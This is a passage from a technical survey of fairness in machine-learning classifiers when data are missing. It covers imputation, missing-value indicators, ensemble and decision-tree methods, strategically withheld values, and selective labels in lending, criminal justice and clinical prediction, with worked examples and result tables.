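The study covered 18 combinations of dataset, group attribute and fairness measure. The table shows the number of combinations in which each factor had an effect with a p-value below 0.05.

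| Factor | Combinations with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Type of classifier | 16 of 18 |
| Method of handling missing values | 13 of 18 |
| Reason values were missing | 4 of 18 |

Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the type of missingness has little effect on fairness, but they tested every model on complete data. Their experiment therefore shows how imputation affects what a model learns, not what happens to new applicants with missing values. It also can't detect the loss in Feng and colleagues' theorem, which arises when predictions are made for people whose missing values are informative.

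One plausible reason for the wider gaps is that filling in half of a strong feature's values makes the feature look less useful, so the model relies more on other features, some of which may be proxies for the group. Deleting rows at random does not weaken the feature in this way.

Jeong and colleagues applied fairness methods after imputation, which Caton and colleagues and Bhatti and colleagues did not, and found that no imputation method was best in every case. On COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues' constraint worked much better after mean imputation than after nearest-neighbour imputation. On Adult, the reductions method worked better with mean imputation, but Zafar and colleagues' constraint worked slightly better with nearest-neighbour imputation. The missing values in both datasets were artificial, and Jeong and colleagues chose rates of missingness to give an ordinary model a large gap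 between groups, so the effects may be larger than usual.

Real data can also have values missing much more often for some groups than for others. In a survey of more than 23,000 US high school students, the education level of a student's second caregiver was missing for 36% of white and Asian students and 51% of students from under-represented minorities. Feng and colleagues used this survey to predict mathematics scores, combining mean, nearest-neighbour and iterative imputation with three fairness methods. The best imputation method again depended on the fairness method. Developers therefore have to test the two together, on records with the same kinds of missing values as those the model will be used on.

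## Training fair classifiers that use the pattern of missing values

A lender that fills in missing incomes usually discards the record of which applicants left that field blank. Some methods keep this record, called the missingness pattern, and train fair classifiers on it along with the other data. Feng and colleagues developed four such methods, three for linear classifiers and one for any classifier. Jeong and colleagues designed a decision tree that needs no imputation.

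### Marking the blanks

The simplest method adds one column per feature, with a 1 where the value is missing and a 0 where it is present. The developer then fills in every blank with zero. This loses no information, because the added columns, called missing-value indicators, distinguish the filled-in zeros from the real ones.

Suppose a linear model scores applicants by

w × income + b × blank + constant

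with income in thousands of dollars. Someone who leaves the box blank gets b points, the same as someone with an income of b/w. If training sets w to 0.1 and b to 4.1, a blank counts as an income of $41,000. The model therefore learns its own fill-in value, and this value depends on how well people with blanks repay, not on what they earn. If they often default, a blank might count as only $20,000. In the previous section's example of 1,000 people, where a blank answer identified everyone with Y = 1, a single indicator would restore perfect accuracy.

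An indicator shifts the whole score but can't change how much the other features count. Affinely adaptive classifiers can. The coefficient of feature j becomes

wⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ × mₖ

where mₖ is 1 if feature k is missing and Wⱼₖ is the resulting adjustment. Years in the current job could then count for more when the lender doesn't know an applicant's income. To train such a model, the developer adds a column for each product of an indicator and another feature. With 30 features, 10 of which have blanks, that makes 290 extra columns, which is a lot to estimate from a small group.

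### Splitting people by what is missing

A developer could also train a separate model for each missingness pattern. But 10 features allow 1,024 patterns and 30 allow more than a billion, so most patterns would have few examples or none. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) finds that missing values in real data are often concentrated in a few patterns, which makes separate models more practical.

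Feng and colleagues group similar patterns together instead:

1. They start with everyone in one cluster.
2. For each feature, they consider splitting the cluster into people who have a value and people who don't. They rule out splits that would leave fewer than k people on either side, or a group's share of either side below β or above α.
3. For each remaining split, they train an ordinary linear classifier on each side and add up the losses. They make the split with the lowest total if it beats a single classifier for the whole cluster.
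4. They repeat this on the new clusters until no split helps, then train a fair classifier on each cluster.

The limits on size and balance give each fair classifier enough people from every group, but they can block informative splits. In the previous section's example, 60 people from group 0 and 120 from group 1 leave the income box blank, so group 1 would make up 67% of the cluster with blanks. In their experiments on real survey data, Feng and colleagues capped each group's share of a cluster at 60%, which would rule out this split.

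Fairness within each cluster does not guarantee fairness overall. Suppose that, in both groups, one classifier accepts 80% of repayers who state their income and another accepts 40% of repayers who don't. Each classifier satisfies equal opportunity. But if 10% of group 0's repayers and 30% of group 1's leave income blank, the overall true positive rates are 76% and 68%. The developer therefore has to check the gap across all clusters combined.

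### An ensemble of fair classifiers

FairMissBag, Feng and colleagues' method for non-linear models, works as follows:

1. It divides the training data by group and outcome. From each of these cells, it draws as many people as the cell contains, with replacement.
2. It adds missing-value indicators to the new dataset and fills in the blanks.
3. It trains a fair classifier on the result.
4. It repeats these steps, 10 or 20 times in the experiments. For each new applicant, it either picks one of the classifiers at random or averages their scores.

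Every new dataset therefore keeps each group's original base rate, whereas Kamiran and Calders's resampling would make the base rates equal. Feng and colleagues argue that keeping the original rates is better when the groups' rates really differ, for example when a disease is more common in one group.

Picking a classifier at random preserves equalised odds. Let pⱼ be the probability of picking classifier j, and suppose no classifier has a gap in true positive rates above ε. The ensemble's gap is then

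|Σ pⱼ × (TPRⱼ₀ − TPRⱼ₁)| ≤ Σ pⱼ × |TPRⱼ₀ − TPRⱼ₁| ≤ ε

The same holds for false positive rates. The proof relies on the classifier being chosen independently of the applicant. Pattern clustering chooses the classifier based on which fields the applicant left blank, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Feng and colleagues say that a similar argument justifies averaging the scores. The argument holds for the groups' average scores, but not for decisions made with a threshold. Suppose three classifiers each accept 60% of the repayers in both groups. In group 0, all three accept the same people. In group 1, 90% of repayers are each accepted by two of the three classifiers, and the rest by none. The average score is 0.6 in both groups, but a threshold of one half accepts 60% of repayers in group 0 and 90% in group 1. The lender therefore has to choose at random or set new thresholds for the averaged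 scores.

### A decision tree with a branch for blanks

A decision tree can handle missing values without filling them in. If it splits people by whether their income is above $45,000, it can send those who stated no income down whichever branch works better. It can also split people by whether they stated an income.

Jeong and colleagues' method, Fair MIP Forest, chooses all of a decision tree's splits together, whereas ordinary training picks one at a time and ignores group membership. It minimises the error rate plus λ times the gap between groups, which can be measured in accuracy, false positive rates, false negative rates, or both false positive and false negative rates. Because it penalises the gap in the tree's actual decisions, it doesn't need the smooth substitutes that gradient descent requires.

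This precision requires a lot of computation. The method solves a mixed integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which feature each branching point uses, which way it sends missing values, and the path of each training example through the tree. A tree with three levels of splits has seven branching points and eight endpoints, and needs 36 yes-or-no variables per example. With 200 examples, that makes 7,200 variables, and the time needed to find the best solution can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

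To limit computing time, Jeong and colleagues trained each tree on a batch of 200 or 400 examples and stopped after 60 seconds. Training 30 trees took about half an hour, while an earlier integer-programming method needed more than 15,000 seconds for one tree. Because training stops early, the trees may not be the best possible. The forest decides by majority vote, so its gap can also be larger than that of any single tree, as in the example of the three classifiers.

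### Combining the pattern with fairness methods

Feng and colleagues' methods change the data that a fairness method receives, so they work with resampling, fairness penalties and post-processing. With a fairness penalty, for example, training sets the value used in place of a missing entry partly to reduce the gap between groups.

| | Reweighing | Fairness penalty | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
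| Indicators and adaptive coefficients | Same weights, more columns | Applies to the wider model | Set on scores that reflect the blanks |
| Pattern clustering | Separate weights for each cluster | Separate penalty for each cluster | Separate for each cluster, or common to all |
| FairMissBag | Applied to each resampled dataset | One penalised model per dataset | Set for each model |
| Fair MIP Forest | Possible by weighting the errors | Built in | Possible using the share of trees that vote to accept |

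Feng and colleagues tested six fairness methods, including Zafar and colleagues' constraint, the reductions method and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. They did not test reweighing.

### Where the gains appear

Feng and colleagues first deleted values artificially from COMPAS and from a larger reconstruction of Adult. They balanced the data, which left 4,206 defendants and 11,996 people respectively. In COMPAS, they deleted the number of prior convictions at these rates:

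| Type of missingness | Share of values deleted |
|---|---|
| MCAR | 20% for everyone |
| MAR | 10% for women, 40% for men |
| MNAR | 10% for people who did not reoffend, 40% for people who did |

The experiments combined the linear methods with FairProjection, which adjusts the scores of a trained model. Under MCAR and MAR, these methods performed about as well as imputation. Under MNAR, missing-value indicators and adaptive coefficients did much better than imputation, especially in accuracy. FairMissBag also did much better on the MNAR version of COMPAS. Pattern clustering rarely found a useful split in either dataset.

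The design makes these MNAR gains easy to achieve. If half of all defendants reoffend, 80% of those with a missing value do, compared with 40% of the others. Real court data are unlikely to contain such a strong signal, because courts record prior convictions before anyone knows who will reoffend.

The High School Longitudinal Study, the student survey described in the previous section, is a better test because its missing values are real. Both research teams predicted mathematics scores from 11 features and left out students whose race or score was missing. A second caregiver's education was missing for 35.5% of White and Asian students and 51.0% of underrepresented minority students. Jeong and colleagues attribute this gap to single-parent families, which are more common among the minority students. Most other gaps were smaller. For example, the first caregiver's education was missing for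 22.8% and 29.8% of the two groups, respectively.

Feng and colleagues plotted accuracy against disparity for each method. The gains over imputation depended on the fairness method:

| Fairness method | Effect of using the missingness pattern |
|---|---|
| FairProjection | All three linear methods did better |
| Zafar and colleagues' constraint | Indicators did slightly better; adaptive coefficients gave the highest accuracy but a larger gap |
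| Reductions method | Indicators did better |
| Hardt and colleagues' post-processing | Indicators made no improvement |

Pattern clustering produced an average of 2.5 clusters when each had to contain at least 500 students, and 1.3 when each had to contain at least 4,000. FairMissBag improved the reductions method with two of the three types of imputation. With FairProjection, it mostly gave higher accuracy but a larger gap. Some of FairMissBag's benefit may come from combining many models rather than from the indicators.

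On this survey, Jeong and colleagues' forest was more accurate than the other methods when a larger gap in false negative rates was allowed. The reductions method reached the smallest gap, about one percentage point. On COMPAS, with prior convictions deleted for 40% of Black and 10% of white defendants, the forest was the most accurate at any gap. On Adult, it only matched the combination of the reductions method and mean imputation. The forest had an advantage in these comparisons because it combined 30 trees, while the baseline and some of the other methods used a single model.

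Clustering did best on artificial data with 2,400 people and two features. A high value of the first feature predicted Y = 0 when the second was present and Y = 1 when it was missing. Clustering was almost perfectly accurate with very little disparity. With imputation, Zafar and colleagues' constraint could match that disparity only by predicting no better than chance. Adding an indicator for missing values can't solve this problem because it can't reverse the first feature's coefficient. Adaptive coefficients can solve it in principle, but Feng and colleagues report that clustering beat them too.

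### Applicants who hide an unfavourable value

If a lender treats a blank income field as $41,000, anyone who earns less has a reason to leave it blank. The lender could refuse everyone who leaves the field blank, but some applicants have an innocent reason for doing so, and the lender can't tell who they are.

Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, call a classifier truthful if no one can get a better decision by hiding a value. One of their methods is a logistic regression in which every feature and coefficient is zero or positive and a missing value counts as zero, so reporting a value can never lower a person's score.

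They tested it on credit data from four countries, after randomly deleting 20% of the values to simulate data missing for reasons other than deliberate hiding. They then calculated the results if every applicant hid whichever values it was most advantageous to hide. Half of the people in each dataset had the favourable outcome, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Data and method | Accuracy if applicants are honest | Accuracy if they hide values |
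|---|---|---|
| Australia, 4 features: separate models for different patterns | 80.8% | 54.5% |
| Australia, 4 features: imputation | 79.6% | 79.1% |
| Australia, 4 features: truthful regression | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Germany, all features: imputation | 66.3% | 52.3% |
| Germany, all features: truthful regression | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Separate models did worst in the Australian test because applicants could choose which fields to leave blank to get accepted. Imputation is safe only when the imputed values count against the applicant.

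A classifier that uses a missing-value indicator can also be truthful, but only if it treats a blank no more favourably than the lowest income anyone could state. This penalises people who can't supply the figure. If the lender refuses everyone with a blank, and blanks occur at random within each group at rates of 10% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, the loan classifier's true positive rate falls from 80% to 72% in group 0 and from 60% to 42% in group 1, which widens the gap from 20 to 30 points. Krishnaswamy and colleagues accept that truthful methods may harm groups with more missing data. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if the lender approved anyone who stated nothing, every applicant could get a loan by doing the same.

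### Blanks that stand in for race

If one racial group leaves a question blank more often, an indicator for the missing answer can act as a proxy for race. In the loan pool, group 1 makes up 67% of the people with a blank income but only 34% of the others. Suppose the blank is the model's only information about group membership. With the costs used earlier to illustrate the reductions method, the model would accept people with a blank if their chance of repaying was above 43%, and other people if it was above 51%. The lower threshold helps group 1 on average, but it also rewards anyone who leaves the question blank. Without a fairness constraint, the indicator can instead hurt group 1. If people with blanks default more often overall, the model gives lower scores to everyone with a blank, and most of them are in group 1.

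In medical data, patterns of missing values that help prediction can also differ between groups. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, predicted short-term survival for 36,296 intensive-care patients from their laboratory tests. Adding indicators of missing values to one type of imputation raised the AUC from 0.738 to 0.786. Doctors placed more test orders on the first day for patients who later died than for survivors (7.6 against 5.7 on average), so testing patterns partly reflected how ill patients were. But doctors also placed fewer orders for Black patients than for others (5.2 against 5.9).

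In simulations with 10,000 majority patients and 100 from a marginalised group, missing-value indicators helped the marginalised group when doctors recorded a test only if they suspected an abnormal result. The indicators hurt that group when poor access to care caused the missing values, because only the marginalised group had missing values in that simulation, so the indicator gave information about group membership but not about illness.

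*Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* reports a similar problem in a model that directs patients to palliative care. Indicators produced the largest racial disparities of the missing-data methods it compared, and would have sent more resources to white patients. The result comes from a single site, but together with the simulations it is a good reason to compare each group's error rates with and without indicators before using them.

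### When the pattern changes after deployment

Suppose few people with blank incomes repaid in the past, so the lender's model refuses anyone with a blank. The lender then launches a phone app that loses the income of a random 20% of applicants from group 1. The group's true positive rate falls from 60% to 48%, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 32 points, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

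Indicators can make some changes of this kind easier to correct. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study data that differs between two settings only in how values go missing. They show that if the model can see which values are missing, the problem becomes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. Developers can often correct for this by reweighting the training data. If missing values are indistinguishable from real zeros, the best linear model from the first setting can do arbitrarily worse in the second than predicting the average for everyone.

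Reweighting would not fix the problem with the phone app, however, because blanks used to be a sign of likely default and are now often caused by a software fault. The lender would need to repair the app or collect new outcomes for people with blanks.

In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 ways of handling missing values, without adding any fairness methods. When the type of missingness was the same in training and use, most left the gap in true positive rates close to that of a model trained on complete data. When the type or rate of missingness changed, the gap could change considerably, and in no consistent direction.

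In one experiment, 30% of the test rows had missing values, which missForest filled in. With MCAR training data, the gap stayed close to the complete-data gap only if the training rate was also 30%. With MAR training data, it stayed close at training rates of 10% and 50%, but not at 30%. The dataset had only 952 people, so part of this may be noise. A lender can at least monitor the share of missing values in each group as soon as people apply, long before it learns who repays.

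## People and outcomes that past decisions left out of the data

Lenders learn whether their borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Courts can't observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date if released. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for people whom an earlier decision approved or released.

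Some datasets leave out people entirely, and their missing records are called censored rows. Lenders may delete the applications they refuse, and police search records include only people whom officers searched. The German credit dataset used in several of the studies above covers only people who received a loan.

If only the outcomes are missing, a lender can still check demographic parity by running a new model on every past application and comparing acceptance rates between groups. It can't do this if entire rows are missing. In both cases, it can't directly measure true and false positive rates among all applicants.

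Goel and colleagues distinguish both problems from a third, in which the decision changes the outcome. For example, a jail sentence might change whether someone reoffends. Their analysis assumes that granting a loan does not affect whether the person can repay it.

### A gap that borrowers' records hide

In the loan pool, 420 applicants in group 0 and 200 in group 1 would repay. Suppose an earlier lender refused 40 of the 420 and 80 of the 200. In both groups, a new model accepts 90% of the past borrowers who repaid and 30% of the refused applicants who would have repaid.

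| Applicants who would repay | Past borrowers the model accepts | Refused applicants the model accepts | Real true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 342 of 380 | 12 of 40 | 354 of 420 (84%) |
| Group 1 | 108 of 120 | 24 of 80 | 132 of 200 (66%) |

The lender has outcomes only for past borrowers, so it measures a true positive rate of 90% in both groups. Among all applicants who would repay, the groups' true positive rates actually differ by 18 points. The model's acceptance rate is 60 points higher for repayers the old lender accepted than for those it rejected, and the old lender's own acceptance rate for repayers differed by 30 points between the groups. Multiplying these two differences gives the 18-point gap.

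An equal-opportunity penalty would be zero on this data, and a lender setting group-specific thresholds would see no reason to change them. Reweighing can also fail. If the old lender had also accepted 133 of the 180 people in group 0 who would default, and 42 of the 200 such people in group 1, then 74% of borrowers in each group would have repaid. Every weight would be 1, so reweighing would change nothing, even though the repayment rates among all applicants would still be 70% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

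A lender learns even less by testing its current model only on people that model accepted. The model accepted everyone in that data who repaid, so its true positive rate is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap measured this way is always zero.

### What a lender can recover from its borrowers

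Goel and colleagues use causal graphs to work out which quantities a lender can estimate correctly from censored rows if it has enough of them. In these graphs, the past decision is a variable that determines whether a person's row is present.

If a computer made past lending decisions using only recorded features and group membership, the result is the same as when those variables determine which rows are complete. Borrowers with a given record repay at the same rate as all applicants with that record would have, but data on borrowers do not show how common each record was among applicants.

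A human decision maker may also use information that nobody recorded. For example, a judge can see whether a defendant's family came to court, which may also predict whether the defendant will reoffend. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records, and the loan officer speaks to their employers. Half get a good reference, and 40 of these 50 would repay, compared with 20 of the other 50. If the officer lends only to applicants with good references, the repayment rate in the data will be 80%, although the true rate for applicants with this record is 60%. Adding more borrowers chosen the same way would not correct the error. The outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR), because whether an outcome is missing depends on the reference, which is unrecorded and also predicts repayment.

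| How the past decision was made | Probability of repaying, given features and group | Mix of features among applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, from recorded information | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| By a person, using unrecorded facts that affect repayment only through recorded features | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| By a person, using unrecorded facts that affect repayment directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

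Adding an algorithm's advice to the human decision doesn't change these results, but reversing the direction of cause and effect can. The second row assumes that features cause the outcome, as income might cause repayment. If the outcome is instead a skill that causes the recorded feature, such as a test score, the ordinary estimate of the probability is wrong.

"Recoverable" also requires that the old decision gave people some chance of acceptance, whatever their recorded characteristics. An automated lender with a strict income cut-off has no borrowers below it. A new model can only extrapolate to those applicants from people with higher incomes, and the extrapolation may be wrong even though the old decision used only recorded information.

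### Fairness methods on censored data

Goel and colleagues tested how much censoring matters in practice. They trained a logistic regression on Adult and on COMPAS, then deleted the training rows whose predicted chance of the favourable outcome was below 6% for Adult or 55% for COMPAS. They left the test data intact and applied fairness methods from AIF360.

With reweighing, a pre-processing method, censoring the training data raised the acceptance gap on the test data from 7 to 24 points on Adult and from 12 to 23 on COMPAS. It also raised the gap in true positive rates from 3 to 13 points on Adult and from 1 to 23 on COMPAS.

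For post-processing, the gap in the censored training data was compared with the gap in the test data. The figures are absolute differences in percentage points, so they don't show which group was ahead.

| Post-processing method and target | Adult, training and test | COMPAS, training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated equalised odds, false positive rates | 0.7, 7.3 | 0.2, 6.1 |
| Calibrated equalised odds, false negative rates | 0.3, 3.8 | 0.6, 9.9 |
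| Changing decisions near the threshold, acceptance rates | 3.9, 11.4 | 2.3, 26.5 |

The one in-processing method, tested only on Adult, limits differences between groups in the share of accepted people who lack the favourable outcome. The ratio between the groups' shares did not get worse. It was 0.63 in the censored data and 0.68 in the test data, where 1 is parity.

The reweighing result is the most convincing, because it compares models with and without censoring on the same people. In the other comparisons, ordinary overfitting could explain part of the difference between training and test results. The deletion rule used only recorded features, so all these failures occurred in what should be an easier case than deletion based on unrecorded features.

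### Which group loses

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, explain why the group that past decisions treated more harshly tends to remain at a disadvantage. Suppose the old lender accepted people in group 0 with middling scores but required excellent scores from group 1. The data would then include only unusually strong repayers from group 1. A threshold that accepts 90% of them will reject many ordinary applicants from group 1 who would repay.

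For each group, let Δ be the model's true positive rate among all applicants minus its rate among the people in the data. If the lender has set thresholds that equalise the measured rates, the real gap is

Δ₀ − Δ₁

In the loan example, this is −6 − (−24) = 18 points. Kallus and Zhou call the difference in past treatment "disparate benefit of the doubt". They prove that if Δ is larger for one group than for the other across a range of thresholds, any equal-opportunity adjustment within that range disadvantages the group with the smaller Δ.

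In one simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, past approvals depended only on recorded features and chance. The repayment probabilities were correct, but the thresholds set to equalise true positive rates were wrong. Every adjustment that equalised the measured rates at a level between 58% and 95% left the disadvantaged group with a lower actual rate.

Their real-world example is New York's stop-and-frisk policy. They trained a model to predict who was innocent, using police records of people whom officers stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They then adjusted the model's thresholds so that, in these records, it wrongly targeted the same share of innocent people in every racial group, and estimated what those shares would be in the city's population.

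| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the police records | 11% | 14% |
| White, city population | 11% | 15% |
| Black, city population | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, city population | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, city population | 20% | 22% |
| Other, city population | 16% | 17% |

Under equalised odds, the model missed 20% of weapon carriers in every group in the records, but in the city population it missed 22% of white carriers and 12% of white Hispanic carriers.

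The city figures are estimates. Kallus and Zhou weighted the stops to match the city's residents by precinct and race, and assumed that residents' other features matched those of people of the same race stopped in the same precinct. Those features include 30 reasons for suspicion that officers could record, and most residents probably never give an officer any of them. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful. The comparison is better evidence that error rates that are equal among people stopped may not stay equal when the mix of precincts changes.

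### When a fairness constraint repairs the data

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that an equal-opportunity constraint sometimes corrects for missing people. A different example pool has 750 people in group 0 and 250 in group 1. In each group, half of the applicants look promising, and 80% of these repay, compared with 20% of the rest. The best classifier accepts the promising half of each group.

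Now suppose four in five of group 1's repayers are missing from the training data, purely by chance.

| Group 1 | Would repay | Would default | Repayers left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| Not promising | 25 | 100 | 5 |

Even among group 1's promising applicants, the data now has more defaulters than repayers. Refusing everyone in group 1 produces 25 errors in this data, while the classifier that is best in reality produces 30. An ordinary model therefore refuses the whole group, which produces 125 errors in reality, compared with 50 for the best classifier.

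The equal opportunity constraint prevents this. Because the deletions are random, 20 of the 25 remaining repayers are promising, so the best classifier still has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups and satisfies the constraint. A model that refuses everyone in group 1 must also refuse everyone in group 0, which adds 225 errors there. Constrained training therefore selects the best classifier, and real accuracy rises from 72.5% to 80%.

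Blum and Stangl also allow some defaulters to be missing and some repayers to carry the wrong label. Let r be group 1's share of the population and η the best classifier's error rate. Let β₁ and β₀ be the shares of group 1's repayers and defaulters who remain in the data, and ν the share of the remaining repayers whom someone has mislabelled as defaulters. Equal-opportunity training recovers the best classifier if

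(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first condition fails, refusing everyone produces fewer errors in the biased data, and if the second fails, accepting everyone does. Both conditions hold when group 1 is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, no matter how severe the bias is.

Other interventions work less widely:

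| Method | Missing repayers | Mislabelled repayers | Missing people and wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equalised odds | Yes, under the conditions | No | No |
| Giving group 1's repayers more weight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

Equalised odds fails when labels are wrong because the best classifier accepts many repayers who are mislabelled as defaulters, and these are counted as false positives, which raises the measured false positive rate in group 1. Weighting can fail when two biases cancel. Suppose a quarter of group 1 would repay, but the data mislabels half of them as defaulters and omits two thirds of the true defaulters. The recorded base rate is still 25%, so the weights change nothing and both biases remain.

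The result depends on the strong assumptions that both groups have the same base rate and that the best classifier is equally accurate in both. The first assumption fails in the original loan pool, where the base rates are 70% and 50%. If the best classifier has unequal true positive rates, no equal-opportunity constraint can recover it.

Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data and no bias in group 0's records. They also assume that the bias within group 1 is unrelated to features, so that a strong repayer is as likely to be missing from the data as a weak one. But lenders refuse people who look risky, which is why Kallus and Zhou reach the opposite conclusion.

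*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting. It also derives conditions under which demographic parity works, and extends the equal-opportunity result to error rates that vary between people. The bias lowers the apparent chance of repaying for everyone in group 1 but keeps them in the same order. In the example, 80% becomes 44% and 20% becomes 5%, so a lower threshold for group 1 still separates the promising applicants from the rest. Selection on unrecorded information can change the order, which no threshold can correct.

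*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes software that adds this kind of bias to a dataset so that developers can check whether a fairness constraint recovers the original classifier in their own case.

### Weighting borrowers to represent all applicants

A lender that has kept its refused applications can weight its borrowers to represent similar people it refused. Kallus and Zhou use the same kind of weights as for incomplete rows, but replace the probability that a row is complete with the old lender's probability of accepting someone with the same features and group. The true positive rate is then the weighted count of repayers whom the new model accepts, divided by the weighted count of all repayers.

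Suppose the new model accepts everyone with savings and nobody else. In group 1, the old lender accepted 82% of applicants with savings and 18% of those without.

| Group 1 borrowers who repaid | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 108 | 1.22 | 132 |
| Without savings | 12 | 5.67 | 68 |

The weighted true positive rate is 132/200, or 66%, which is correct. The same calculation for group 0 gives 84%. The lender can now see the gap and adjust its thresholds. But 12 people represent 68, so a few unusual borrowers could change the estimate considerably. If the old lender had refused everyone without savings, weighting could not make up for their missing outcomes.

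If refused applicants' rows are missing, an unlabelled sample of the whole population can take their place. Each training record's weight is then its frequency in the sample divided by its frequency in the training data. Kallus and Zhou used census data this way for New York.

Both versions assume that the old decision was unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same recorded features and group. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates what happens when such an assumption fails, using simulations of models that predict heart disease from electrocardiograms. Whether a patient had the diagnostic test depended on the model's inputs and on another factor. Weights based on the inputs alone could not correct the false associations that this selection created.

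*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses a related approach on consumer loans, extrapolating from funded applicants to the rest. It compares this approach with training on funded applicants alone, as Fairlearn does by default, and evaluates the models on all applicants and on funded applicants only. The researchers conclude that lenders need to account for selective labels when they test a model as well as when they build it.

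### Guessing the missing outcomes

Credit-scoring specialists have long tried to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some of them argue that any benefit is pure chance, while others see moderate gains.

Recent methods infer outcomes for only some of the refused applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) do this and add a separate correction for testing the model. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* infers outcomes only for refused applicants who resemble accepted ones and whose predicted outcomes are confident. It reports a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference.

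Guesses can also hide a disparity. The old lender accepted 60% of group 1's repayers, against 90% of group 0's. Suppose a model predicts that 40 of the 238 people refused in group 1 would have repaid, when 80 would have. The lender then counts 160 repayers instead of 200, and its true positive rate appears to be 120/160, or 75%. If the predictions for group 0 are right, a gap of about 30 points looks like one of about 15. Valdrighi and colleagues give the general formula:

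measured rate = real rate × (1 − r × ε/φ)

Here r is the share of the group the lender refused, ε is the average amount by which the predictions for refused people are too high, and φ is the share of the group counted as repayers. For group 1, the factor in brackets is 1.25. A lender that tunes its decisions to shrink the measured gap may therefore only be exploiting errors in its predictions.

Statisticians can also handle outcomes that are missing not at random (MNAR) by using a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but had no influence on who got a loan among people with the same outcome and other features. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable in that study or in a second, much larger case. This problem is general because lenders use whatever predicts repayment, so the variables that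 would be informative enough are the ones that influenced their decisions.

### Lenient and strict decision makers

When applications are randomly assigned to decision makers, differences between the decision makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 random applicants from group 1. The strict officer accepts 50, of whom 40 repay, and the lenient officer accepts 80, of whom 55 repay. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, the 30 additional borrowers account for 15 additional repayments, a repayment rate of 50%. An estimate based only on the strict officer's records would be 80%.

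*Leniency Designs* (2025) explains the main requirements. Applicants must reach officers at random, and an officer may affect repayment only through the decision to lend. An officer who also coaches borrowers would violate the second condition. When there are many officers, the estimate of each one's leniency is noisy, and the guide recommends a method designed to avoid the resulting bias.

Unlike weighting, this approach works even if officers use unrecorded information. But both officers would refuse 20 of the 100 applicants. Anywhere from none to all of those 20 might repay, so the group's base rate could be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

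### Accepting some applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to a random share of the people the model would refuse. In the loan example, the old lender refused 238 people in group 1. Lending to a random tenth of them would mean about 24 loans, of which 8 would be repaid. Each of these borrowers would count as 10 people in the estimate, which would require no assumption about the old lender's reasons. But 16 people would default, damaging their credit records, and with only 8 repayers, the margin of error on the group's true positive rate would be at least 13 percentage points.

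Valdrighi and colleagues' method, SELLF, combines such exploration with weighting and predicted outcomes. It penalises both the measured gap and policies under which accepted and refused people become too different. They tested it in a lending simulation where each applicant's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default.

| Lending policy | Real gap in true positive rates | Reward |
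|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods that use accepted people only | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness method that knows every outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, refusing the least promising applicants outright | 5 points | 1,326 |

The three fairness methods did little better than pure profit seeking, because the gap they tried to reduce was always zero. SELLF nearly closed the real gap, but at a high cost relative to the 1,000 in resources that every policy started with. In a simulation of school admissions with a different fairness measure, no method brought the gap below the target of 5 points. SELLF also learns by repeatedly making real decisions, which Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge may be unacceptable where the stakes are high.

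### Rules that need only recoverable quantities

Goel and colleagues suggest designing the decision rule around the data that are available. They consider selection in stages, such as when an employer screens application forms and then interviews the people who pass. An earlier method for this problem needs the joint distribution of form and interview results among all applicants. Past records can't supply it, because nobody interviewed the people who failed the first stage.

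Their algorithm, DF², works as follows:

1. From past records, it estimates the probability of success given the form, and given the form and interview together. Both are recoverable if past decisions used only recorded information.
2. When a new group of people applies, it calculates each person's probability of success from the form.
3. It chooses a fixed number of them to maximise the average probability, while giving the groups equal acceptance rates or equal estimated true positive rates.
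4. It repeats the last two steps after the interviews, for those who remain.

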